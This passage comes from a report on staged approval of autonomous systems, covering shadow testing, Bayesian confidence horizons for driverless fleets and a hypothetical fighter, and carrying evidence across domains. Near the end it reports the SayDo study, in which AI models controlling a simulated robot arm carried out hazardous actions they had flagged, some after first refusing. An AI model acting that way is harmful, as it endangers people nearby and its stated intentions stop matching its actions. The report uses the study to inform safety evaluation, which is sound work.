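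Shadow attacks are harder to judge because the system never carried them out. If later images show that what the fighter identified as a radar was a civilian radio mast, evaluators can tell without a simulation that jamming it would have been wrong. If it was an enemy radar, they still do not know whether jamming would have worked or would also have disrupted a nearby airport. They should therefore judge the identification from the observed facts, estimate the likely effects by reconstruction, and keep the two results separate.

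A reconstruction simulates what did not happen, starting from the last moment before it would have diverged from what did. Salako and Muhammad cite Schwall and colleagues, who did this for driving on public roads and also modelled how other road users might have responded, since another driver may brake when the car brakes. The result depends on the model, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that it may not be definitive.

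Evaluators can partly test their reconstruction method in a simulator. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains that real driving never provides a second outcome to compare with the first. Its benchmark therefore runs the same simulated world several times. In one run, the car does what it originally did. In another, it takes a different action while the rest of the world replays identically. Researchers can give a method only the first run, have it predict the second, and check the prediction. This shows whether the method works in the simulator, but it cannot confirm that real drivers would behave like simulated ones, especially as the other vehicle in the benchmark follows a fixed script.

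Some cases will remain undecided because different reasonable assumptions about how others would have reacted lead to different answers. Leaving these cases out would bias the results towards easy cases. If 30 cases out of 3,000 are undecided and the authority cautiously treats them as errors, the observed error rate is 1 in 100 even if the other 2,970 decisions were all correct.

### When the record leaves out the kind of failure

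An assessor may receive a log that records only that a monitor failed, not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad calculated how this missing detail affects the confidence an assessor can justify. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which updates confidence from evidence while assuming the worst starting beliefs the assessor's knowledge allows. Although the method is cautious, it can give higher confidence when the detail is missing.

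In their example, the assessor is initially 90 percent confident that the monitor fails on no more than about 1 decision in 9 billion, and needs 95 percent confidence in some upper limit on its failure rate. Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes between types of failure. Suppose it then fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Roughly 10 billion further correct decisions are enough to restore 95 percent confidence if the assessor does not know the type of failure, but about 10 trillion are needed if the type is known. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night, each making ten decisions a second, would take about 12 days to make 10 billion decisions and about 32 years to make 10 trillion.

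Even the larger figure assumes the assessor has evidence that neither type of failure is practically impossible. Without that evidence, one failure whose type is known reduces the justified confidence to zero, and further successes cannot restore it.

This happens because a sceptic might start out believing that a good monitor would occasionally raise a false alarm but would never miss a danger. If the log shows that the monitor missed a danger, the sceptic has to conclude that it is not a good one. If the log records only "failure", the sceptic can still think the monitor is good, because the failure could have been a false alarm. The assessor with the less detailed log therefore ends up more confident in the monitor.

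Salako and Muhammad suggest a way to use logs that don't record the type of each failure. The assessor calculates the confidence for every possible combination of types and uses the lowest result. Two failures of unknown type, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers or one of each. This keeps the conclusion cautious, but if any combination gives zero confidence, the assessor can claim nothing. It is usually better to record the type of each failure in the first place.

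Their figures are an illustration, not a prediction of how many crashes a car would have. The calculation assumes that evaluators judge every case correctly and that decisions are independent, and it leaves out near misses and differences in severity. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about independence, confidence rose at first as successes accumulated but eventually fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. Even so, the comparison gives good reason not to assume that a cautious calculation can make up for poor records.

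### Errors that never build up

The main weakness of shadow decisions is that an action nobody carries out has no consequences to observe, and better logs cannot fix this. The weakness matters most when a task consists of many small actions, each of which affects the next.

Suppose steering software runs in shadow while a person drives, and at one moment it would have pointed the car two degrees too far to the left. The error looks trivial, and the software makes its next decision from the right position because the person has kept the car there. If the software were steering at 15 metres per second and did not correct the error, the car would be half a metre off its path after one second and a metre off after two. The software's view of the road would also be from a position that no good driver had been in, where its next decision might be worse.

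Driving software can be tested "open-loop", where it makes plans for recorded situations but does not carry them out, or "closed-loop", where it steers and each action determines what it sees next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. Shadow records have the same limits because they also contain decisions about situations that someone else's driving produced.

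The gap can be large. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models on turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that judges a four-second plan made from a recorded moment, the four models with scores planned turns successfully 86 to 95 percent of the time. When the same models had to steer through turns in three realistic simulators, they passed only 9 to 68 percent, although the rules were more lenient. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 percent.

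Gao and colleagues then looked for the cause. They started each turn in one of the simulators from eight slightly different positions, and the same model often passed from one position and failed from another. The two drives usually looked alike until the car entered the junction, where the failing car's heading drifted away from the passing car's. In another experiment, they chose turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance. The models then failed between a fifth and a third of these turns, depending on the model, but only when the car was rotated to one particular side. Moving the car five centimetres sideways had almost no effect.

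They also tried the reverse, taking 71 failed turns and correcting each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than two degrees. The models then completed 36 without incident. When the researchers applied corrections of the same size in a random direction, the models completed only three. This is strong evidence that small heading errors caused many of the failures, although about half of the turns still failed after correction.

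Inside junctions, one model's plans left a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path in 2 to 3 percent of frames when the model started from recorded positions, and in 12 percent when it was driving. A shadow record would contain only the lower figure, because the model does not drive while the record is being made.

Some open-loop scores predict driving performance much better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same driving systems on recorded data and in a simulator where the systems steer. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human's had no significant correlation with driving performance, and the system that stayed closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM's combined score, whose factors include collisions, staying on the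 road and making progress, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Some rankings still changed. On recorded data, SafeDrive had the best collision score and came third overall, but it fell to fifth when it had to drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which led to penalties for driving too slowly. They suggest that small errors that accumulate may explain some of the remaining differences, but they did not test this directly.

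The two studies are compatible, because a test on recorded data can rank systems roughly correctly while greatly overstating how well all of them drive. Shadow records could help an authority choose between two versions of a steering program, but it should not assume that a version with a 95 percent success rate in those records will do as well on the road.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one in which the software steers and other road users react. A single simulator may not be enough for the second test. In Gao and colleagues' study, one model passed 68 percent of turns in one simulator and 9 percent in another. Evaluators could be misled in the same way if they use only one simulation to estimate what would have happened had the system carried out its decisions.

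Shadow decisions are better evidence when each decision stands largely on its own and has an answer people can check, such as whether a signal comes from an enemy radar. They are weak evidence that a system can fly in close formation, where success depends on hundreds of small corrections. For such a task, the authority should use shadow records mainly to find faults, and then require short supervised trials in which the system has real control and plenty of room for error.

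### How many missions it takes

Even where shadow decisions are good evidence, they can accumulate slowly. Suppose evaluators examine 3,000 independent cases of a possible electronic attack and find no wrong decision. By the rule of three, this supports the claim that the system errs in at most about 1 in 1,000 such cases. If such a case arises once in 200 missions, collecting 3,000 of them takes 600,000 missions, or 30 years for a hundred fighters each flying 200 missions a year.

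Counting every log entry as a separate case can make evidence seem to build up much faster than it does. If the attack software updates its decision ten times a second during a five-minute encounter, it logs 3,000 entries. These all concern one radar in one place, and if the software has misidentified the radar, all 3,000 may be wrong for the same reason. Evaluators should normally count the encounter as a single case, and as a failure if any serious error occurred.

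The 3,000 cases also support an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 only if evaluators recognise every wrong decision. If they recognise only half, finding no errors in the same cases supports a rate of at most 1 in 500. They can measure the share they recognise by slipping cases with known answers into the files that reviewers receive.

One way an authority can shorten the wait is to ask for less evidence if the next step includes good supervision. A record of 300 clean cases supports an error rate of 1 in 100, and a supervisor who catches 90 percent of errors would reduce the rate of uncorrected errors to 1 in 1,000. Collecting 300 cases takes 60,000 missions, or three years for the same fleet. The smaller sample is enough only if testers have measured the supervisor's catch rate on this kind of decision.

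The authority should also decide whether its limit applies to each encounter or to each mission. If there is one encounter in every 200 missions, an error rate of 1 in 100 encounters means 1 error in 20,000 missions. That may be acceptable if an error briefly disrupts equipment, but not if it could kill someone. The calculation no longer holds if commanders start sending the aircraft where encounters are common.

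Flying in busier areas can also collect cases faster. If a possible target appears on one mission in 20, the fleet can collect 300 cases in 6,000 missions, which would take less than four months. But the radars there may be easier to identify, or there may be more civilian signals to confuse the software. Evaluators need to compare these encounters with those in the intended operating domain before they use the results.

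Testers can also stage encounters on a range, where they know what each transmitter is. This is the best way to study rare and dangerous situations. However, testers choose which situations to stage, and may not think of the ones that would confuse the software most. If the aircraft handles 2,700 staged encounters and 300 real ones correctly, evaluators should report the two results separately, because only the 300 are a sample of what it meets in the field.

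## Calculating how much more operation a safe record supports

Once evaluators have a clean record for a task, the authority can use it to decide how much more of that task the unchanged system may do. If a system must almost never cause serious harm, no record that is practical to collect can prove outright that it is safe enough.

### Why full proof is out of reach

American roads saw 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013 (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*). To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, the rule of three requires 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a fatality. Kalra and Paddock published this result in a 2016 study for RAND. A hundred test cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need 55 years. One fatality would raise the requirement to about 435 million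 miles. A commercial fleet of thousands of cars can cover the distance much sooner, but it must first be allowed on the roads.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the same obstacle in other industries. Civil aviation rules set a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing for that would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. For design faults, including those in software, Western aviation regulators therefore ask developers for evidence of good practice rather than statistical proof. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent evidence, including statistical tests. This is feasible because a nuclear plant has several layers of safety systems, so the reliability target for each one is usually less extreme.

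Strong confidence in the design reduces the distance the cars must drive, but testing can still take too long. Bishop and colleagues cite an analysis in which the assessor is already 90 percent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. They would still need 69 million miles without a fatality, which would take the hundred test cars almost 14 years to drive. Such confidence in a new car also seems hard to defend.

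### The confidence horizon

Bishop and colleagues asked how much more operation an authority can allow after a record without mishaps, while keeping the probability of a mishap during that further operation below an accepted limit. They call this amount the confidence horizon. If the authority accepts a 5 percent risk, the horizon is the amount of future operation that it can be 95 percent confident will pass without a mishap. Some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and completing that without a mishap justifies more.

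This Bayesian confidence differs from the classical confidence behind the 275 million miles, which means that a car worse than the target would have at most a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a fatality. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that in the Bayesian approach, the assessor starts with probabilities for the possible failure rates and updates them as results come in. This gives a probability about this particular system, which is what the authority wants to know.

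Ordinary Bayesian inference is difficult to apply here because it needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubted that experts could supply these probabilities. People who judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions daily and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns how often any of them really fails.

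Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In the version that Bishop and colleagues used, the assessor supplies only *P*, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. A system without such a fault will never cause a mishap through its own decisions. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic starting beliefs compatible with *P*.

To derive the result, let *x* be the chance that a system with a dangerous fault would have got through the past record without a mishap. Suppose the authority is considering future operation *k* times as long as the past. If the chance of a mishap stays the same and mishaps are independent, the faulty system gets through both periods with probability *x*^(1 + *k*). A faultless system certainly gets through both. The probability of a clean future, given a clean past, is therefore:

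confidence = (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1 + *k*)) ÷ (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

The numerator is the chance that both past and future operation are clean, and the denominator is the chance that past operation is clean.

Nobody knows *x*, so the method finds the value between 0 and 1 that makes the confidence lowest. If *x* is close to 0, a dangerous fault would almost certainly have caused a mishap already, so the clean record is strong evidence that there is none. If *x* is close to 1, the fault causes mishaps so rarely that the next period will probably be clean too. Confidence is 100 percent at both extremes and lowest between them, where a fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden but common enough to cause a mishap soon.

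Setting the slope of the formula to zero locates the worst case:

*P*(1 − (1 + *k*)*x*^*k*) = *k*(1 − *P*)*x*^(*k* + 1)

At that point the confidence equals (1 + *k*)*x*^*k*. This formula also follows from a more general result in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). For *P* = 0.92 and *k* = 5, the solution is *x* ≈ 0.692, and the confidence is 6 × 0.692^5, or about 95.2 percent. The confidence is higher at other values of *x*, such as 96.0 percent at *x* = 0.5 and 97.0 percent at *x* = 0.9.

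Working through the probabilities gives the same answer. Before operation, the chance of a dangerous fault is 8 percent. In the worst case, a faulty system had a 69 percent chance of completing the recorded period without a mishap, so the clean record lowers the chance of a fault only to 5.7 percent. That faulty system would have an 84 percent chance of causing a mishap in a period five times as long. Multiplying 5.7 percent by 84 percent gives a mishap risk of about 4.8 percent for the longer period.

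Giving every possible fault the same *x* is conservative, even though some faults would cause mishaps far more often than others. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that a mixture can only raise the confidence. Suppose faulty systems have, on average, a 70 percent chance of completing the record without a mishap. If 70 percent of them are certain to complete it and the rest are certain to fail, a clean record rules out all the bad ones, and future operation looks safe. If each has the same 70 percent chance, a clean record doesn't separate better systems from worse ones, and each has only a 17 percent chance of surviving a further period five times as long.

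Their paper also warns that an assumption can sound cautious and still understate the risk. An assessor might assume that if the system has a fault, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This looks very pessimistic, because a faulty system would then fail on half of all demands on average. But a system that bad would fail almost immediately, so a short clean record seems to rule out a fault. With *P* = 0.92 and 1,000 clean demands, this assumption puts the risk of a mishap in the next 5,000 demands at about 1 in 14,000, compared with about 1 in 21 in the worst case compatible with the same *P*.

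This kind of caution requires a longer safe record. Salako and Muhammad compared an assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely with one who takes from that belief only the probabilities of three broad ranges. To be 99 percent confident that the next 46 demands will be free of failure, the first needs 4,602 clean demands and the second needs 39,000 to 47,000, depending on where the ranges divide. An assessor with good evidence for a more detailed belief should use it, but such evidence will usually be missing for a new kind of machine.

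The authority still has to choose how much risk to accept. If it approved 20 unrelated systems, each up to its 95 percent horizon, it could expect about one of them to have a mishap. The horizon limits the chance of any mishap but not the number of mishaps or their severity, so a 5 percent chance is far too high if a single mishap could kill many people.

### Why a growing fleet uses up the horizon faster

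The horizon is measured in units of operation, such as vehicle-months, so an authority has to convert it into calendar time before it can set an expiry date.

If *k* = 5 and the fleet stays the same size, one clean year supports five more. If the fleet grows, it operates more each month than it did in the past, so the same record supports less than five years.

Suppose vehicles join at a constant rate, starting from none. After time *t*, the number of vehicles is proportional to *t*, and the total operation so far is proportional to *t*². The record supports a total, past and future together, of (*k* + 1) times that amount. The fleet reaches this total at time *t* × √(*k* + 1), so the time still available is:

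horizon = (√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*

For *k* = 5, the factor is 1.45, so one clean year supports about 17 more months of operation, compared with 60 for a fleet of constant size. The production rate makes no difference as long as it is constant, because faster production increases past and future operation in the same proportion.

A change in the production rate does affect the horizon. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a manufacturer has produced vehicles steadily for five years and has a horizon of 7.2 years. Doubling production immediately cuts the horizon to 5.8 years. Quadrupling it cuts the horizon to 4.5 years, and recovery takes another three years of safe operation.

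Their most useful example is a vehicle for a restricted site, such as a mine or a factory. Five vehicles operate for 24 months without a mishap, a record of 120 vehicle-months. With *P* = 0.92 and a required confidence of 95 percent, this record supports 600 more vehicle-months. A fleet of five would take ten years to use them, but the operator plans to add 10 vehicles a month.

If the new vehicles start work at the beginning of each month, the original five use 50 vehicle-months over the next ten months, and the new ones use 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 550. The total is 600, so the horizon has dropped from ten years to ten months. A one-year approval would run two months longer than the record supports. If no mishap occurs, the horizon recovers to about 13 months within half a year, but the authority must decide before it knows whether one will occur.

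The operator can avoid most of the drop by growing the fleet more slowly at first. In a plan worked out by Bishop and colleagues, the operator adds 3 vehicles a month from month 24 and 10 a month from month 36, and the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The horizon is shortest around month 30, before the faster growth begins, because it already extends well into that period. The authority therefore needs to know the operator's production plans as well as the current fleet size. The slower start leaves the site with 84 fewer vehicles than the original plan, which seems a small loss in return for an approval that can run for a year with some months to spare.

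### How much of the answer comes from prior confidence

The values below, from Bishop and colleagues, are the prior confidence *P* that an assessor needs for each amount of future operation.

| Future operation ÷ past operation (*k*) | *P* for 90% confidence | *P* for 95% confidence | *P* for 99% confidence | Months that one clean year supports, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
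| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 109 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 28 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.2 |

In the top rows, the record adds almost nothing. To be 95 percent confident about a future 100 times as long as the past, the assessor has to be about 95 percent confident already. The record also adds little at the restricted site. With *P* = 0.92, its operator could claim 92 percent confidence in the fleet's whole future before any vehicle had moved, because a faultless system never causes a mishap. Two years without a mishap raise this to 95 percent, but only for the next 600 vehicle-months.

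The lower rows depend much more on the record. An assessor who thinks a dangerous fault is 50 percent likely can still be 95 percent confident about a future one-fifth as long as the past. For a future as long as the past, the formula reduces to 2√*P* ÷ (1 + √*P*), so the same assessor would be 83 percent confident. If *P* is zero, however, the method guarantees no confidence, because nothing rules out a very dangerous system that has been extremely lucky.

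The horizon is therefore very sensitive to *P*. If the assessor at the restricted site could justify only *P* = 0.82, the record would support 120 more vehicle-months instead of 600. At 10 new vehicles a month, that would last four months. With *P* = 0.5, the supported operation would last about six weeks. An operator who wants to expand quickly has a strong reason to argue for 0.92, and no one will be able to tell from a few clean months that the figure was too high.

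This is a reason to ask for short extensions. An authority that never approves more operation than the system has already completed can still double the total at each step. Seven doublings would turn 120 vehicle-months into more than 15,000. But the authority would have to review the record seven times, and a mistaken *P* would do less harm at each step than if the first approval covered everything.

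### Defending the prior confidence

Strigini and Povyakalo suggested two ways to support a value of *P*. The developer may have made a series of similar products by the same process, all of which proved free of dangerous faults. Or it may know from experience roughly how many faults there were to begin with and what share of them its checks catch. Neither gives certainty. Past products may contain undiscovered faults, and the new one may differ from them in a way that matters.

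Good development does not guarantee reliable software either. Capable organisations spent a great deal on the early Space Shuttle software and on the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system. Bishop and colleagues point out that the Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the Ariane 5 system was certain to destroy the rocket.

A high *P* is most plausible for a simple function. On a restricted site, a safety monitor might only have to detect a fixed obstacle with a laser sensor and brake if the vehicle approaches too fast. Engineers could check such a function thoroughly enough to be confident that it has no dangerous fault. If the monitor prevents every mishap of concern, *P* can refer to the monitor alone, and the learned driving software need not be faultless. On the hypothetical fighter, a high *P* would be much easier to defend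 for the lock that stops the aircraft transmitting than for the aircraft's ability to recognise a radar.

When experts have to judge *P*, formal methods of questioning them can make their reasons easier to examine. In their 2026 work on the detail in operating logs, Salako and Muhammad mention asking experts how surprised they would be by various patterns of success and failure. They also advise repeating the calculation when materially different starting values are defensible. For the restricted site, if assessors cannot agree on a value between 0.82 and 0.92, they would report a horizon of four to ten months, and the authority should plan for four.

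### Systems that surely have some faults

No one can seriously claim that a car driven by learned software on ordinary roads has no dangerous fault, so for such systems Bishop and colleagues replace "no fault" with a very low probability of a mishap. The assessor states a confidence *P* that the probability of a mishap in each unit of operation is at most a small number *q*.

The earlier result needs only one correction. In the worst case, a good system's mishap probability is exactly *q*, the highest allowed. The assessor therefore multiplies the confidence from the simple formula by (1 − *q*)^*F*, the chance that such a system completes an amount *F* of future operation without a mishap. The correction has little effect while *F* is small compared with 1/*q*.

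In their example, an assessor is 80 percent confident that a test car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. The authority requires 90 percent confidence in mishap-free testing, which gives *k* = 3. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, for 13 vehicle-months. The record then supports 39 more vehicle-months, so the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months. They would cover 390,000 kilometres, and the correction lowers the confidence by less than half a percentage point.

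The same reasoning fails for a large fleet. If the plan were to drive 70 million kilometres, the correction would halve the confidence. More driving without a failure would not help, because the method keeps assuming that the good system fails at rate *q*. If the assessor had started with *q* at 1 in 1,000, the prediction would still assume that rate after a billion demands without a failure, which is absurd. To support more driving, the developer needs other evidence for a lower *q*, such as more extensive simulation or proofs of particular safety properties.

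Even an acceptable car becomes unlikely to keep a clean record as its mileage grows. A car that has one fatal accident per 100 million miles has about a 10 percent chance of having one within its first 10 million miles, and about a 50 percent chance within 70 million. The horizon is therefore suited to the early life of a public-road vehicle. Much later, enough accidents will have occurred to estimate the rate with ordinary statistics. Bishop and colleagues admitted that their method did not cover the period in between.

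A mishap during the early period removes all the confidence that the simple method can guarantee. It proves that the system has a dangerous fault, and the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a very bad one. Strigini and Povyakalo considered this loss of confidence correct, since people normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails and look for the cause. Salako and Muhammad showed in 2025 that later success can rebuild some confidence, but only if the assessor could justify a more detailed belief at the outset, including substantial confidence that the failure probability is very low even if it isn't zero. Whether to pause the system in the meantime is a separate decision.

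### When the past does not resemble the future

The calculation assumes that every unit of operation has the same chance of a mishap, which requires that the machine and its use stay the same. This is reasonable for a factory crane whose owner avoids altering it, but not for a car whose developer updates it every few weeks. After an update, the authority needs a separate argument for applying the old record to the new version.

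Past operating conditions also have to be representative of future ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter operation, and note that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will work.

Growing the fleet can itself change the operating conditions. Bishop and colleagues suggested that public roads might become gentler as automated cars become common, but a confined site could become harsher as vehicles are added. Five vehicles form 10 pairs that might collide, while the 245 vehicles that the original plan would put on the site after two years would form almost 30,000. If the vehicles seldom met during the pilot, the authority has little evidence about how they behave when many operate close together. It could run the five vehicles close together for some weeks before allowing the fleet to grow.

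### When successes come in runs

Independence is harder to check. Bishop and colleagues considered it an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. Salako and Zhao tested how much this assumption matters, using a model in which one result can influence the next. Its two unknowns are the overall probability of failure and the probability of failure right after another failure. If the second is higher than the first, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes.

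*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an assessor who wants to show that a nuclear protection system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. The assessor thinks the tests are probably independent but allows a 5 percent chance that their results cluster. Because of this doubt, the assessor's confidence rises at first but eventually falls as failure-free tests accumulate. Salako and Muhammad later found the same pattern for a driverless car's safety monitor.

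The reason is that the assessor has not ruled out an extreme case, in which the system either passes every test or fails every test, depending on conditions that never change during testing. If the bad conditions have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the system has a 99.99 percent chance of passing all its tests, however many there are. By contrast, a system with a low but real failure rate, whose failures are independent from test to test, becomes less likely to have produced a clean record as the record grows. After enough tests, unbroken good conditions therefore become the better explanation.

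In their paper on correlated tests, Salako and Zhao found that if the assessor allows that the system may be faultless, confidence no longer falls as clean tests accumulate, but levels off below certainty. If the assessor is 70 percent confident that there are no faults and gives clustering a 5 percent chance, the ceiling is about 93 percent. More clean tests cannot raise it, because a faultless system and one that has only met good conditions would produce the same record.

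Without that possibility, a very small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the conclusion. After 100,000 tests with no failures, an assessor who assumes independence can be 99 percent confident that a system with some faults fails on no more than about 1 demand in 21,000. In Salako and Zhao's example, a doubt of 0.35 percent, which most assessors would probably not think to mention, weakens this limit to 1 in 10.

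These are worst cases, and an assessor may have good reason to exclude them. The figures also do not carry over directly to the restricted site, because they concern limits on the failure probability, not the confidence horizon. But the same weakness applies there, because the horizon formula assumes that a faulty vehicle would have had a fresh chance to fail on every trip.

A few failures can help, because they show that the tests can produce failures and that someone notices them. This rules out the extreme case, in which testing could never reveal a failure. In Salako and Zhao's examples with driverless cars, confidence could eventually approach certainty after a failure or two, although it took far more driving. An authority can get some of the same reassurance without a fatal accident, from near misses and interventions by the runtime monitor, if they occur under varied conditions and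 the logs capture them. If a fleet reports none of these in a year, evaluators should check that the recorder works before they extend the approval.

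## Carrying evidence over to a new task, place or software version

The confidence horizon assumes that the machine and its use stay the same, but every widening of scope changes at least one of them. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past experience as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They found this too strict, because a small change seldom ruins a reliable system, but they admitted that it is hard to calculate how much relevance the old evidence loses.

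The loss depends on what has changed. The examples below use the hypothetical fighter.

| Change | Example | What the old record still shows | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operating domain | Reconnaissance moves from a desert range to a foggy coast | How the same software handles situations that both places share | Situations that are new or much more common |
| Riskier task | The aircraft starts electronic attack | Reliability of shared parts; what the attack software would have chosen | What happens when the aircraft carries out those choices |
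| New software | Developers retrain the vehicle recogniser | Reliability of the unchanged parts; recorded cases to replay | Whether the new version has faults that the old one lacked |
| Less supervision | The controller stops watching | How the human and machine performed together | What the machine does when nobody can step in |

Where possible, an authority should make only one of these changes at a time. If the fighter gets new software and moves to the coast in the same week, and its errors then double, nobody will know which change to reverse.

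### A new operating domain

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how strongly a clean record in one domain counts as evidence in another. In their example, a driverless car has worked in a city through autumn and winter and will now work there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but the frequency of rain, darkness and heavy traffic changes. They count experience in scenarios, short sequences of events on the road.

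The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000, and starts with these beliefs:

- For each season, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000.
- The assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in a summer scenario than in a winter one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base this on adverse scenarios making up 9 percent of the total in summer and 14 percent in winter.

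The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, so its answer should hold for the worst starting beliefs that fit these inputs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues put the confidence at 0.844 after 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter driving. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it only to 0.899. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less because the starting beliefs limit how much it can raise the confidence.

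These figures are not very consistent. In the worst case, each clean summer scenario raises the odds in favour of the claim by about 0.09 percent, so a rise from 0.844 to 0.899 should be equivalent to about 550 summer scenarios, not 120. The confidence figures also seem too high. An assessor could hold the following beliefs about the car, which satisfy all the inputs.

| Starting probability | Chance of failure per winter scenario | Chance of failure per summer scenario |
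|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

Updating these beliefs gives a confidence of 0.827 after 200 clean summer scenarios and 0.847 once the 1,000 winter ones are added. About 160 more summer scenarios would give the same gain, which is close to the published figure of 120. The paper leaves out its proof, so it is hard to tell why the two figures differ. On either figure, the winter record helps only a little, because it cannot rule out the third row, in which the car is perfect in winter and poor in summer.

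The "no worse" belief also needs more support than a count of adverse scenarios. Suppose the car fails in 10 of every 10,000 adverse scenarios and 1 of every 10,000 ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate is then 2.3 per 10,000 in winter and 1.8 in summer, when adverse scenarios are rarer. But if summer also brings out cyclists, and the failure rate in ordinary scenarios doubles, the summer rate rises to 2.7, making the car less safe than in winter despite the better weather.

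A larger limitation for staged fielding is that the method applies only when the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones, and widening a system's scope usually means moving to harder conditions. An authority that starts with quiet roads in daylight will next want to approve busy roads or night driving, and it cannot honestly claim 90 percent confidence that these are no worse.

For a harder domain, evaluators can divide the old record by condition. Suppose the fighter has flown 3,000 reconnaissance flights without a mishap, 2,850 in clear weather and 150 in fog. By the rule of three, the record supports a mishap probability of at most 1 in 1,000 for that mixture of weather. On the coast, half the flights will be in fog. The clear flights support a limit of 1 in 950 and the foggy ones only 1 in 50, so the limit for the coast is the average of the two probabilities, about 1 in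 95. Confidence also drops from 95 to about 90 percent, because either limit could be wrong. Another 500 mishap-free flights in fog would improve the coastal limit to about 1 in 350, while another 5,000 in clear weather would barely change it.

Testers can also make the trial harder than later service, so that the "no worse" argument applies. Salako and colleagues set two conditions for this. Each type of situation must be as difficult in the trial as in service, and the types that cause more failures must come up more often in the trial. If 60 percent of trial flights are in fog, compared with 50 percent in service, and the aircraft fails more often in fog, then it should do no worse in service. The argument fails if testers have misjudged which situations are hard. This is a particular danger with software faults, because testers can usually only guess from other systems where such faults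 tend to appear.

### A riskier task

No comparable argument covers a riskier task. A clean reconnaissance record cannot show that the fighter's jamming is no worse than its photography, because the aircraft has never jammed anything. The record does show how reliable the engine, the data link and the shared software are, and how often possible targets appear. It may also include shadow decisions, although these cannot show the effects of an attack. The system must also meet a higher standard for the riskier task. A recogniser wrong about 1 vehicle in 100 may be good enough when an analyst checks the photographs, but far too poor when the aircraft acts on the answer.

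The shadow decisions should come from the same software that will later act, running in the same way. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six general-purpose AI models on eleven laboratory and household tasks, each with a harmless instruction and a hidden hazard. In one, a colleague asks for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. The models chose the dangerous action in 14 percent of episodes when asked in a chat what an imagined robot should do, and carried it out in 47 percent when they controlled a simulated robot arm. Both figures include episodes in which a model first refused, then gave way when the operator insisted.

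The increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2 to 80 percent. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. Across all settings, the models had pointed out the hazard before acting in 73 percent of the unsafe episodes, so most of these episodes can't be explained by a failure to notice it. The figures for single models are rough because the test covered eleven tasks and one simulated arm, but the gap is large enough to show that asking a machine what it would do is a poor substitute for recording what it decides. A hospital supervisor can learn a good deal by asking a resident what they would do, because the supervisor has reason to expect the resident's answers and actions to roughly agree.

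### New software

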